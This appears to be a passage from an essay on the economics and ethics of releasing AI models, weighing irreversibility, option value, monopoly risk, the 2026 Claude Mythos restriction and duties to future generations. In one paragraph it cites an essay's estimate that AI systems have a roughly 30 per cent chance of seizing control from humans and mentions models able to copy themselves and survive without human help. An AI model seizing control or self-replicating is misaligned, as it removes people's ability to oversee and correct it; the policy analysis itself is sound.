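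Economists have disagreed about AI policy partly because they make different assumptions about how society learns about the risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about them as time passes, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that some harms appear only through use. A laboratory may detect a system's direct effects but miss how people change their behaviour in response. For example, AI that writes essays could discourage students at first and later give them new ways to learn. Gans finds that faster adoption is better if people can learn about the harm only by using AI and can stop using it, and if the harm is not too likely.

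Irreversibility complicates this result. In Gans's model, an optimistic planner, who would adopt AI fully if they could not learn more, should then hold back somewhat. A pessimistic planner, who would otherwise adopt no AI, may have reason to adopt a little.

The same thing happens in the numerical example if the developer can learn the answer only by releasing. Waiting then teaches it nothing and is worth 12, while an immediate release is worth 22. But a full release reveals the answer too late for the developer to use it. Suppose instead, as Gans does, that the developer can release to a share x of users and cannot later reduce that share. Gains and losses are proportional to the share, and a danger comes to light with probability x. The expected value is then 12 + 30x − 20x², which is highest, at 23.25, when the developer releases to three quarters of users at first. If the probability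 of danger were 0.38, never releasing would be better than releasing to everyone at once, but starting with about 63 per cent of users would still have a slightly positive expected value.

Fisher and Hanemann stress that the answer depends on how much of the step one has to take before learning anything. If releasing to a handful of users revealed every danger, the developer could get almost the full 32, though only a hosted model allows a release that limited. If a period of hosting brought the same benefit of 10 and always revealed the danger, hosting first would be worth 42, more than any plan in the table. But hosting cannot reveal everything, because it does not show what people would do with modified copies.

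The general result is also less secure when a release can be partial. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need modifying when development can be partial. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the prospect of learning still favours less irreversible choices in more cases than economists had generally recognised. One exception is when people are very reluctant to accept less in one period in return for more in another.

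### When nobody can give the probabilities

It may be impossible to justify a specific probability, such as 0.2, that a new AI capability is dangerous. The OECD chapter discusses climate change as a similar case, and notes that waiting can still be worthwhile if it gives people better information about the probabilities. But if they cannot learn more, they gain nothing by waiting. Anyone who argues for postponing a release because "we do not know enough" should therefore also say what they expect to find out, and how.

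One can sometimes decide without an exact probability. In the simplest version of the example, where the answer always comes and no rival intervenes, one only needs to know whether the probability of danger is above or below one in ten. With q, h and b included, the same method at least helps people find what they disagree about. Two people may agree that the model is probably safe but disagree about whether to wait because one expects a rival's release within weeks.

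Another approach is to choose the plan with the smallest worst-case regret. A plan's worst-case regret is the most it could fall short of the best plan for the situation. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies this approach to rules that people must set before they know how productive safety research will be. It compares the rules across thirteen sets of assumptions and measures regret in percentage points of catastrophe probability.

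In the numerical example, a developer that waits and learns regrets losing 10 if the model is safe, while one that releases now regrets losing 90 if it is dangerous. The rule therefore favours waiting. It would favour waiting just as strongly if the chance of danger were one in a million, which is a serious objection when people have even a rough idea of the probability. The rule also depends on which possibilities its user lists. If the list includes a rival who is certain to release, waiting still loses 10 in that case and prevents none of the harm.

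Elaborate modelling does not remove this difficulty. Commey compares four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the AI model under controlled access is best in 7.7 per cent of them when the assumptions vary within narrow ranges, and in 32.3 per cent when they vary within wide ones. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. Commey also lists six necessary quantities that nobody has measured, including how long capable adversaries take to get a substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection.

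There is only a little evidence from outside AI about how much learning is worth in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. By contrast, when 158 people were surveyed about improving water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, the value they placed on being able to wait a year and learn more was over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support in a laboratory experiment for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information later will choose less irreversible positions now. This suggests that people understand the idea, but it does not show how large the value would be for a particular AI release.

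### When the person who learns does not decide

The two-period model has a single decision-maker, who learns the truth, bears all the consequences and makes the second choice. A company that publishes an AI model bears only some of the harm. If it received all the benefits in the example but suffered only a tenth of the loss, releasing now would be worth 10 + 32 − 2 = 40 to it and waiting only 32. It would therefore release at once, although society would do better to wait. With these numbers, the company would make this choice whenever it bore less than half of the loss.

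A company may also wait too long and explain its decision as caution. Commey notes that controlled access protects a company's subscription income and keeps its users dependent on it, whether or not the delay makes anyone safer.

Letting a regulator decide does not solve the problem if the company knows more. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a company that learns both by expanding a technology and by letting time pass. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and it may care less about the harms or gain more from success. The regulator does not know exactly what the company has learned or wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the technology may expand in each period and revising the cap as the regulator itself learns more. If the company chooses to go more slowly to keep its options open,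 the public is at least as well off in expectation as it would have been under the regulator's own preferred path.

This result is useful because the regulator does not have to trust what the company says. But the model contains only one company, so the regulator never has to consider a rival releasing first. A cap on expansion also suits a hosted AI model better than published weights, since nobody could enforce the next cap after publication.

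Keeping the decision open is valuable only if the people who eventually make it use what they know, and they may not be the people who cared enough to wait. By the second period, the developer may have new managers or the country a new government. If there is an even chance that the new decision-makers would publish the model despite a clear warning, the quasi-option value in the example falls from 20 to 10, and waiting has no advantage over releasing now.

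### A reason that needs no duty to later people

This argument holds even if we owe later people no special protection. Someone considering a tattoo has the same reason to wait, even though nobody else will have to live with it. Fisher and Hanemann observe that option value applies to private decisions too. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) uses a related theory to explain why AI companies alternate between long quiet periods, small reversible updates, and rarer changes that are harder to undo. A company can behave this way purely to protect its own reputation.

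The argument does not depend on risk aversion either. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, contrasts it with an idea of option value from the 1960s, which does. The calculations above use only averages, so a loss of 100 with a probability of 0.2 counts the same as a certain loss of 20.

Later people still matter to the calculation because it includes their gains and losses. Suppose that 60 of the possible loss of 100 would fall on people who are not yet born. A developer that ignored them would count a loss of 40 and a quasi-option value of 8, which is less than the first-period benefit of 10, so it would release immediately. It would wait if it gave their losses the same weight as anyone else's. But if nobody will learn anything useful before the second period, the quasi-option value is zero, however many generations will have to live with the result.

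## How withholding can also become irreversible

A developer that withholds a model may not be able to release it later. People who favour caution often say that a developer can always release a model later but can never take it back. The earlier example relied on the same assumption, since waiting was worth 32 and releasing now 22 because the developer could still release the model in the second period if it proved safe.

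Suppose that waiting carries a probability k of losing the option for good. If that happens the developer gets nothing, so waiting is worth 32(1 − k). This is more than 22 only while k is below 10/32, or about 0.31. The loss may also bring lasting harm, for instance if another company has meanwhile gained a hold on the market that nobody can break. If this harm amounts to 50, waiting is worth

32(1 − k) − 50k = 32 − 82k,

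which is more than 22 only while k is below 10/82, or about 0.12.

Both limits assume that the developer always learns in time whether the model is safe. If the chance of learning in time is only 70 per cent, waiting is worth 26 even with no risk of losing the option, and the limits fall to about 0.15 and 0.05. Small risks also add up when a developer keeps postponing. With a 10 per cent risk in each period, the chance of having lost the option after four periods is 34 per cent, which is above even the highest limit.

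### What a delay can make permanent

If a developer withholds a tool that could have saved patients, some may die in the meantime, and publishing it later will not help them. But saving these patients belongs in the first-period benefit that the developer gives up by waiting, which the example sets at 10, so the permanence of their deaths is no reason to count them twice. If the figure of 10 leaves them out, the developer should correct it, and should release the tool immediately if the corrected figure is above 20.

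The number of such deaths depends on what the developer withholds. If it withholds only the weights, hospitals can often still use a hosted model, so deaths occur mainly where doctors need to adapt the model, run it offline or avoid the provider's charges. Withholding the whole model could cause many more deaths.

Releasing a model can also kill people. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, considers open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that they would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. The essay puts that increase at somewhat more than 0.1 per cent a year and COVID-19's toll at around 30 million. An increase of 0.1 per cent would give only 30,000 deaths a year,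 so the estimate requires a considerably larger increase or a deadlier pandemic.

Even so, the essay concludes that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm. Outside researchers could use the weights to study how to keep much more powerful AI under control, and the public would become more aware of what AI can do. This conclusion depends on the author's estimate that AI systems have a roughly 30 per cent chance of seizing control from humans. If governments and companies seemed likely to handle that danger well, the author would no longer accept the deaths. The author would also oppose publishing models that could speed up AI research by about half, or that could copy themselves and survive without human help. The benefit would shrink if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. One reader replied that these researchers had barely used the largest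 open models and preferred small ones.

Withholding can also entrench a monopoly. The only company offering a capability can spend the income on processors and staff for its next model, while its customers build their products around its service. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls the likely result "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies must rent the tools they depend on from a handful of companies. The article concedes that leading models may cost so much to train that only a few companies can make them anyway. Withholding would then be only one cause of the concentration.

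A monopolist may keep the weights safe but no longer want to publish them. AI Frontiers notes that OpenAI released its first open language model in half a decade two days before launching the stronger, closed GPT-5. OpenAI was still able to publish a model, but it chose one weaker than the one it was about to sell. The probability k should therefore include the chance that success makes a developer unwilling to release its best model, as well as the chance that the developer becomes unable to.

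Delaying access to a model can also leave defenders unprepared. If attackers find a weakness in a bank's software and steal data while the bank's staff are still waiting for access to a good enough model, the bank cannot undo the theft by using that model later.

Finally, a withheld model or finding can be lost with the company that owns it, because nobody else has a copy. If the company goes bankrupt, the buyer of its assets may delete files it has no use for. The loss matters little if competitors soon build an equivalent, but it matters more for findings that nobody else is looking for, such as evidence that a safety method failed.

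### Sunk costs and lasting damage

Environmental economists met a similar problem when they applied option value to pollution. In the early examples of forests and wild land, only development was irreversible. But a government that orders factories to install filters cannot recover the money if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes how the prospect of learning more may be a reason either to pollute less today, in case the damage is permanent, or to invest less in pollution control, in case the investment is wasted.

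The outcome depends on how much of the cost is sunk, or unrecoverable. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998 working paper; journal version 2000) summarises an earlier model by Kolstad in which the pollutant never disappears. If controlling the pollutant involves no sunk cost, faster learning lowers initial emissions. If some of the cost is sunk, uncertainty may raise or lower initial emissions.

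Pindyck's own model asks when a government should stop emissions of a pollutant. Stopping costs c for each ton of yearly emissions, and the government cannot recover this money. Each ton already in the environment does damage worth θ a year, and θ changes unpredictably, with volatility σ. A fraction δ of the pollutant disappears each year, and r is the discount rate. In the simplest case, where θ is as likely to rise as to fall on average and every ton emitted stays in the environment at first, the government should act once θ reaches

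θ* = γ/(γ − 1) × c × r(r + δ), where γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²).

Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the government would act once the damage reaches c × r(r + δ). The full threshold multiplies this by γ/(γ − 1), which is greater than one and rises with uncertainty. In Pindyck's numerical example, c is $6,667, r is 4 per cent, δ is 2 per cent and σ is 20 per cent. The ordinary threshold is $16 per ton and the factor is 2, so the government should wait until the damage reaches $32. If the pollutant never disappeared, δ would be zero and the government should act at about $21 instead. Lasting damage is therefore a reason to act sooner, even though sunk costs are a reason to wait.

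In all of Pindyck's models, greater uncertainty favours delaying the policy, because adopting it commits society to its costs permanently, while each month of delay adds only that month's pollution. Pindyck warns that this result depends on how irreversible the policy is, and that treating all of its costs as sunk may be extreme.

Pindyck's reasoning usually favours withholding weights for a short period over publishing them immediately, because publication commits everyone permanently and a developer that waits a month can still publish. It favours release when the restraint would be harder to undo. For example, a long ban on open-weight models might drive their developers out of business, and repealing the ban would not bring their teams back.

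Often nobody knows in advance whether a step is reversible. In *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, Mäler (2002) shows that the best amount of development falls as the probability that it is irreversible rises. The same reasoning applies to withholding, which becomes less attractive as k rises. Mäler also considers the case where people can repair the damage at a constant cost per unit. The prospect of learning more is then a reason to scale back a large initial development, but it can be a reason to expand a small one. Mäler suggests this may explain why serious scholars have drawn opposite conclusions about climate policy.

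### The open letter and Amodei's reply

The dispute over open-weight models in July 2026 was partly about which of these irreversible losses to fear more. In the open letter of 24 July, Microsoft and the other signatories argued that confining advanced AI to a few closed models would create "single points of failure". If attackers broke into such a model, or if it had a fault that outsiders could not detect, everyone who relied on it would be exposed. The signatories also warned that a few providers would control a critical technology. They wrote that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability.

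The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that June illustrated the danger of relying on one provider. It lasted 18 days, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, an essay critical of restricting access. Because the outage was temporary, it is weak evidence of permanent harm.

Dario Amodei replied to the letter within days in a statement published by Anthropic. He agreed with much of it and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but he disputed its claim that broad access helps defenders. He thought it at least as likely that access would help attackers more, and cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines quickly, as an example of how slow defence is in biology. Since nobody can withdraw released weights, people would remain exposed until defences were ready.

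Both sides may be right about different capabilities. Access to a good model can help defenders of software quickly, because a programmer who learns of a flaw in a web browser can sometimes send users a fix within days. Defending against a new virus takes longer, because a health ministry still has to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

But withholding one company's model for a few months would not give the health ministry enough time either, because open models have been catching up with closed ones too quickly. Amodei's argument is a stronger case for measures that bind every developer. The statement called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and according to it these tests would have to be global and include China. It also called for tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation.

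Both sides had a financial interest. Many of the signatories earn money from open models. Anthropic sells access to closed ones, and stricter limits on chips and distillation would slow its Chinese competitors. Amodei acknowledged the accusation that Anthropic wanted to protect its business, and replied that shielding American companies from competition had never been the goal. These interests are a reason to check both sides' factual claims, but they do not show which side is right.

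Some organizations had an interest in both approaches. Microsoft, Nvidia, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation signed the letter and were also launch partners in Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos.

### What the Mythos restriction bought

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread before long and wanted defenders to use them first, so it gave access to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, with up to $100 million in usage credits (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Willison (2026) supported the decision on the day of the announcement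 in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

Some partners used the time well. On 21 April, Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser with 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos had found, according to pancake's *Myths in R2Land* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations.

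Repairs came much more slowly in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May the company had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 97 of them. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and maintainers had fixed 629 (Anthropic, 2026), so the share fixed had risen only from 6 to 12 per cent. In a May update, Anthropic blamed the slow pace on a shortage of people to check the findings, report them and write repairs.

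VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) judged the project much more harshly. It counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record and only 217 marked as fixed, which it called "a staggering failure". Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) checked these numbers and found them accurate but misleading. The 217 excludes flaws that maintainers fixed but the record doesn't mark as fixed, and no public count includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly made in their own products. VulnCheck also sells data about software flaws and ended its article with an advertisement for its products.

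VulnCheck also noted that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger had been exaggerated. But timely repairs would also have kept attacks rare, so we can't tell from this number whether the restriction was worthwhile.

Anthropic opened a scanning service to open-source projects in October, and later experience with it shows why more findings do not always mean more safety. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, according to VulnCheck. The programmer pancake received 372 reports about radare2, a program for analysing software, and found no false alarms. But pancake maintains radare2 largely alone as a hobby, and the project's rules call for publishing and fixing known flaws within 24 hours.

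Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor was brief. On 30 April, just over three weeks after the announcement, Willison (2026) wrote that the British institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. It passed 71.4 per cent of the expert-level security tasks and Mythos passed 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated attack on a company network, though The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the network had no active defences.

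Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend on security benchmarks. That estimate is compatible with a three-week lead over the nearest rival, because the rival may also be well ahead of the trend.

Cheaper models could do some of the same work. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) points to an analysis in which a smaller model did as well when its user gave it more help. R Street Institute reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results from older open-weight models by running several in parallel on the same software. It concludes that Anthropic controlled access to a model but the capability spread anyway. There is some truth to this, but the firms were reproducing results Anthropic had already announced, which made their search easier.

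How long the restriction delayed attackers depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. If it had offered Mythos to all its customers on 7 April, attackers could have tried to misuse it about three weeks before GPT-5.5 was available, but Anthropic could still have monitored them. If it had published the weights, attackers would have had a copy that Anthropic couldn't monitor about five months before open models reached a similar level that September. Most of the protection therefore came from keeping the weights private, which Anthropic also does with its other models.

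The restriction also disadvantaged maintainers outside the programme, who could not use Mythos on their own software. This disadvantage shrank after three weeks, when they could use GPT-5.5. According to the website mythos.one, Anthropic made a model of the same class generally available on 9 June as Claude Fable 5, with high-risk requests going to a different model. In this case, Anthropic was still able to grant general access after withholding it for nine weeks.

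The R Street Institute is more worried about the government's shutdown that June. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after it began, and the institute argues that each interruption sends users to such models. Some may rebuild their products around those models and never return. The institute gives no figures for how many users switched, and 18 days is a short time to replace a model. Repeated interruptions would be more likely to cause a permanent change.

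### When withholding is the harder choice to undo

The claim that a capability's owner can always release it later is most reliable when the wait is short, the owner will still want to release it afterwards, and people can meet their urgent needs in other ways. Anthropic's nine-week restriction of Mythos largely met these conditions. The claim also holds for a capability such as designing a pandemic virus, because few people lose anything while it stays private, and releasing it by mistake could do enormous harm.

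Withholding is much less reliably reversible when an outside group needs the capability to prevent a permanent loss and has no substitute. If only one company had a model that could find the flaws in hospital equipment, and attackers were close to building their own, withholding the model from hospitals could do more lasting damage than sharing it. The company could avoid much of this damage by giving the hospitals hosted access. It would need to publish the weights only if hosting failed to reach enough hospitals.

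A company that withholds a model can't protect the public for long or secure a lasting monopoly if another developer soon publishes an equivalent one. A law that binds every developer could keep a dangerous capability out of general circulation for years, but it could also make the few companies still allowed to use that capability too powerful for a later government to challenge.

Suppose, in the numerical example, that such a law has a 20 per cent chance of becoming impossible to repeal. If the only result is that nobody ever gets to use the model, waiting is still worth 25.6 and is better than an immediate release. If the companies' entrenched power also causes harm of 50, waiting is worth 15.6, and releasing now is better.

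## Whether later generations have a special claim

The calculations so far give later people's losses the same weight as anyone else's. Some people think an irreversible decision calls for more than equal weight, because later people must live with it and cannot change it. Their concern is justice as well as harm. Governments have begun to use similar language. Gentile and Sacconi (2026) cite the United Nations' Declaration on Future Generations and the European Commission's recent strategy on intergenerational fairness.

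Irreversible harm is often worse simply because there is more of it. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) calls this kind of irreversibility "a kind of amplifier". It makes a serious loss more serious, but people don't take special precautions against trivial irreversible losses, such as the loss of wisdom teeth. To find out whether justice gives us a further reason to avoid irreversible harm, we have to compare two decisions that do the same total harm.

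Suppose that a company can offer a model to the public by hosting it or by publishing its weights, and that either way it does no harm for fifty years. Cheaper laboratory equipment then makes the model dangerous to people who were unborn when the company decided. If the company hosts the model, these people suffer harm of 70 before they agree to shut it down, and another 30 from the shutdown because hospitals and businesses depend on the model. If the company publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw them, and the same people suffer harm of 100 before new vaccines end the danger. The figures are expected values, and the benefits are equal. The totals already include quasi-option value, which is whatever later people gain by learning of the danger and acting on it, so if publishing is worse, it must be for another reason.

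### Consent

One possible reason is that later people never agreed to the risk:

1. It is unjust to expose people to a serious risk if they have neither agreed to it nor had a chance to bargain over it.
2. People who are not yet born can do neither.
3. Some releases expose them to a serious risk.
4. Therefore these releases are unjust to them, apart from the harm they do.

As it stands, this argument implies that hosting and publishing are equally wrong, because the people at risk agreed to neither. It also implies that it is wrong to do almost anything with lasting risks, such as building a city on a coast.

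The first premise is doubtful too. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagines a surgeon who can save an unconscious patient from blindness only by scarring the patient's face. The surgeon cannot ask the patient, so operating does not infringe the patient's autonomy. Parfit thinks the same is true of future people, whom nobody can consult.

But suppose the surgeon could choose between two operations with equally good prospects, and the patient could later undo only one of them. The surgeon would then have some reason to choose the reversible one, so that the patient could decide on waking whether to live with the result. Similarly, later people who know of a hosted model's dangers and keep it running have accepted the risk in a way that people stuck with published weights have not. The two cases therefore differ under a weaker premise, that people should be able to refuse a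 risk once they are in a position to. But this premise is a demand for control and no longer depends on what anyone agreed to at the start.

### Compensation

Another complaint is that the people who gain from a release will not pay for the damage:

1. People who gain by imposing costs on others owe them compensation.
2. Those who gain from a release may be dead before its costs fall on later people.
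3. The later people will therefore go without compensation.
4. Therefore the release is unjust to them.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner calls goods "front-loaded" when they benefit the generation that produces them and leave most of the burdens to later ones. In *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, he argues that each generation is tempted to produce too many such goods. He says it seems unethical to impose these burdens without considering the people who will bear them, for instance without compensating them.

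This argument does not distinguish the two cases either, because in both, later people lose 100 and the people who gained are dead. The third premise also fails if the earlier generation leaves something behind. It could set aside a fund worth 100 whichever way the company offered the model.

A fund is less satisfactory when money cannot replace what is lost. Sunstein thinks people often mean this when they call the loss of a species irreversible, because a species is valuable in a different way from money. Suppose that later people lose the freedom to travel and gather without fear of engineered viruses. If the model were hosted, they could regain that freedom by shutting it down, but if it had been published, they might have only the money. Because money cannot make up for losses of this kind, they give a reason to prefer the reversible decision. This reason does not apply to financial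 losses, or to deaths, which neither choice can undo.

### Power

A third argument is about who controls whom:

1. People who hold power over others, and do not have to answer to them, should not use it arbitrarily or extend it without good reason.
2. Earlier people hold such power over later people, who can never hold any over them.
3. An irreversible release extends this power for as long as its effects last, while successors can put an end to a reversible one.
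4. Therefore an irreversible release needs a stronger justification than a reversible one that does equal harm.

Power can shift between people alive at the same time, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* notes that it never shifts between the living and people in the distant future. *Distant Strangers and the Illusion of Separation* points out that the last chance to keep a disaster from becoming irreversible can come centuries before it happens, when the only people able to prevent it are those who will not experience it.

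Under the power argument, hosting is clearly different from publishing. Later people take over the decision about a hosted model and can shut it down at a loss of 30, while the company's decision to publish still binds them after everyone who made it has died. If a shutdown instead meant a loss of 95 and the model did harm of only 5 beforehand, the total would still be 100, but the choice would be worth much less to later people, and hosting and publishing would be almost alike under the argument.

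Some irreversible decisions seem to wrong nobody, which is a difficulty for the argument. The people who eradicated smallpox gave later generations no say, and hardly anyone resents it. Defenders of the argument can reply that this use of power was not arbitrary, because later people have no good reason to want the disease back. But that reply requires some idea of which choices later people will have reason to want. Spiekermann (2019) raises this problem in *Irreversible Losses* by asking why we worry much more about losing the Great Barrier Reef than about filling in a local pond, which may be just as permanent. Part of his answer is that we do not know what distant generations will value, so it is risky to narrow their options. Testing an AI model more thoroughly would not remove this uncertainty, because tests cannot show how people in 2200 will want to live.

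Some philosophers argue that distant generations have no rights against us because they have no power over us. According to the "will theory" of rights, a person has a right only if they can insist on it or waive it, and distant generations can do neither to us. The rival "interest theory" holds that a right protects someone's interests whether or not they can enforce it. The interest theory seems more plausible here, because most people think babies have rights even though babies cannot insist on them.

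Gardiner adds that the problem can grow from one generation to the next, because people in serious danger may be justified in burdening their own successors in self-defence. Permanent surveillance would be such a burden if it were introduced because nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once it has spread.

### Trust

The legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss developed a different argument in the 1980s, with climate change and other environmental damage in mind. In outline, it is this:

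1. Each generation inherits the earth's natural and cultural resources, and may use them, but also holds them in trust for later generations.
2. A trustee must pass on an inheritance with comparable options, quality and access.
3. Some releases would prevent this.
4. Therefore they breach a duty to later generations.

To work out what the trust requires, Brown Weiss (2008), in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law*, imagines a generation that does not know when it will live. Such a generation would want to receive the planet in at least as good a condition as any other generation does, and to be able to use it. She sets out the resulting principles in United Nations University's *Alternative approaches to intergenerational equity*:

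- **Conservation of options:** each generation must conserve the diversity of natural and cultural resources, so that later ones still have enough choices to deal with their own problems and live by their own values.
- **Conservation of quality:** it must pass on the planet in no worse condition than it received it.
- **Conservation of access:** it must give its own members equitable access to what past generations left, and conserve this access for later ones.

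She explains the difference between options and quality with a trust fund that holds shares in two energy companies and a computer company. If the trustee exchanges these shares for shares in worse companies of the same kinds, the fund loses value but remains as diverse as before. If the trustee puts everything into a single oil company, the fund may keep its value but lose its diversity.

The principles have different implications for the hosted and the published model. Conservation of quality does not distinguish between them, since later people lose 100 either way. It also allows a generation to use up some resources if it leaves enough income and knowledge for later people to develop substitutes. Conservation of options counts against publishing, because publishing removes the option of withdrawing the model. One of Brown Weiss's proposed tests for a violation is whether the effects are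 "irreversible or reversible only with unacceptable costs". But conservation of access favours publishing, because no later company or government can cut people off from weights they already hold.

Brown Weiss was writing about the planet and its cultures, so applying her principles to AI capabilities extends them to a new subject. *Environmental Slow AI* (Utz, 2026) applies them to generative AI, but only to environmental effects such as energy and water use. The trust argument counts against a release only if the absence of a capability is part of what we inherited. This is plausible for the ability to start an epidemic, which very few people have, but much less plausible for the ability to write software quickly.

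The trust does not forbid change in general either. The United Nations University chapter warns against turning concern for later people into "a blunt instrument to thwart proposals for change". It would restrict only long-term damage that is difficult or impossible to reverse, with exceptions for extremely compelling reasons other than profit.

### Irreversible acts on both sides

A sceptic may object that every act is irreversible in some respect, so irreversibility cannot make any act specially unjust. Spiekermann (2022) argues in *Irreversible Loss* that a sensible definition avoids this problem, and the power argument does not need a sharp one. The argument can become stronger as an act becomes harder to reverse and as the choice it takes from later people matters more to them. It then barely applies to Sunstein's example of spending an afternoon on tennis instead of work, but applies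 very strongly to publishing a model that can design viruses.

A more troublesome objection is that withholding is also imposed on later people without their consent. The people who gain from a monopoly will not compensate them for a cure that came too late. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) argues that access to AI should be a right of present and future generations, partly because companies train their models on knowledge the public produced. Its main concern is that scarce energy and computing power will lead to restrictions on access, but such a right would also count against some decisions to withhold a model.

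Gardiner's argument about temptation can also be used against withholding. A generation is likely to produce too many front-loaded goods and too few "back-loaded" ones, which burden it and benefit later generations. An open model may be a back-loaded good if publishing it costs the developer years of income and people benefit from it for decades.

The best reply is that the power argument is about protecting later people's choices, so it does not always favour secrecy. If a developer keeps the weights safe and its successors can still publish them, withholding leaves later people more choice. But if withholding helps a few companies gain a position that no later government can challenge, it may leave later people less choice than publication would, and the power argument then counts against it. Anyone who appeals to justice between generations must therefore show which decision later people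 would find harder to undo.

### People who would not otherwise exist

Parfit's non-identity problem challenges the idea that a release could wrong people in the distant future. In one of two cases he compares, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands. The same people would have been alive if the technician had checked, so the technician has clearly made things worse for them. It does not matter that they were unborn at the time. Someone who leaves a man-trap on their land is likewise to blame if it maims a five-year-old ten years later.

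In the other case, a community chooses a risky energy policy that raises its standard of living slightly for two centuries and then causes a similar catastrophe. The policy also changes who is born. A person grows from a particular pair of cells, so parents who conceive a month later have a different child. Even small events can have this effect. During the British miners' strike of 1974, television closed down an hour early, which altered the timing of thousands of conceptions. Parfit argues that after two centuries, nobody alive would have been born under the safe policy. If the victims' lives are still worth living, the risky policy has not made any of them worse off, because without it they would never have existed.

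Publishing a widely used AI model would presumably have the same effect, since it changes where people work and whom they meet. Someone the model harms in 2230 could not truthfully say they would have been better off if the developer had kept the weights private. The problem does not arise for next year's regulators or anyone else already alive. It is also not a reason to publish a model rather than host it, because hosting one also changes who is born.

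The compensation argument is the hardest to defend for people who would not otherwise have existed. Compensation normally restores people to the position they would have been in, and these people would have had no such position.

Parfit denies that a wrong needs a victim. He imagines a health service that can afford only one of two programmes. One treats pregnant women for a condition that would give their children a handicap. The other finds women with a temporary condition that would cause the same handicap, and advises them to wait two months before conceiving, when the condition will have passed. Each programme would lead to 1,000 healthy births a year in place of 1,000 births with the handicap. Only the first helps particular children, because waiting leads to the birth of different ones, but Parfit is inclined to judge the programmes equally worthwhile. If this is right, we can have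 a duty to make sure that whoever lives later lives well, and a release that leads to a catastrophe breaches that duty even if it makes nobody worse off.

People who argue that a release wrongs its victims can define harm differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a threshold view, on which we harm someone if we cause them to live below some minimum, such as having their basic needs met, even if they owe their existence to what we did. This view covers the victims of a catastrophe but handles smaller losses badly, because it implies that a thief who steals a rich person's spare car does not harm the owner.

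The threshold view may also fail to cover the loss of a choice, the subject of the power argument, since people can be healthy and prosperous and still be unable to withdraw a model. But the minimum can include more than material needs. The philosopher John Rawls held that each generation must help secure the conditions in which later people can establish and maintain just institutions. On that standard, a release or a monopoly would wrong later people if it made self-government impossible for them, but not if it only removed a less important choice.

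Another reply, from Brown Weiss, is that generations hold rights as groups, whoever their members turn out to be. We can tell whether the planet has deteriorated without knowing who will live on it. This explains how we could apply such rights, but it is less clear why a group should have a complaint if none of its members does. She also argues that if we recognised duties but not rights, we would be tempted to define the duties in our own favour. That is a good practical reason to speak of rights, but it does not show that they exist.

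### Counting outcomes alone

Longtermists believe that we should be particularly concerned with how well the long-term future goes. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) defend this view without appealing to consent, power or trust. They argue that all the consequences of an act matter, whenever they occur, and that most of the people affected may live far in the future. If humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving for another billion years, with ten billion people in each century, the expected number of future people is 100 trillion.

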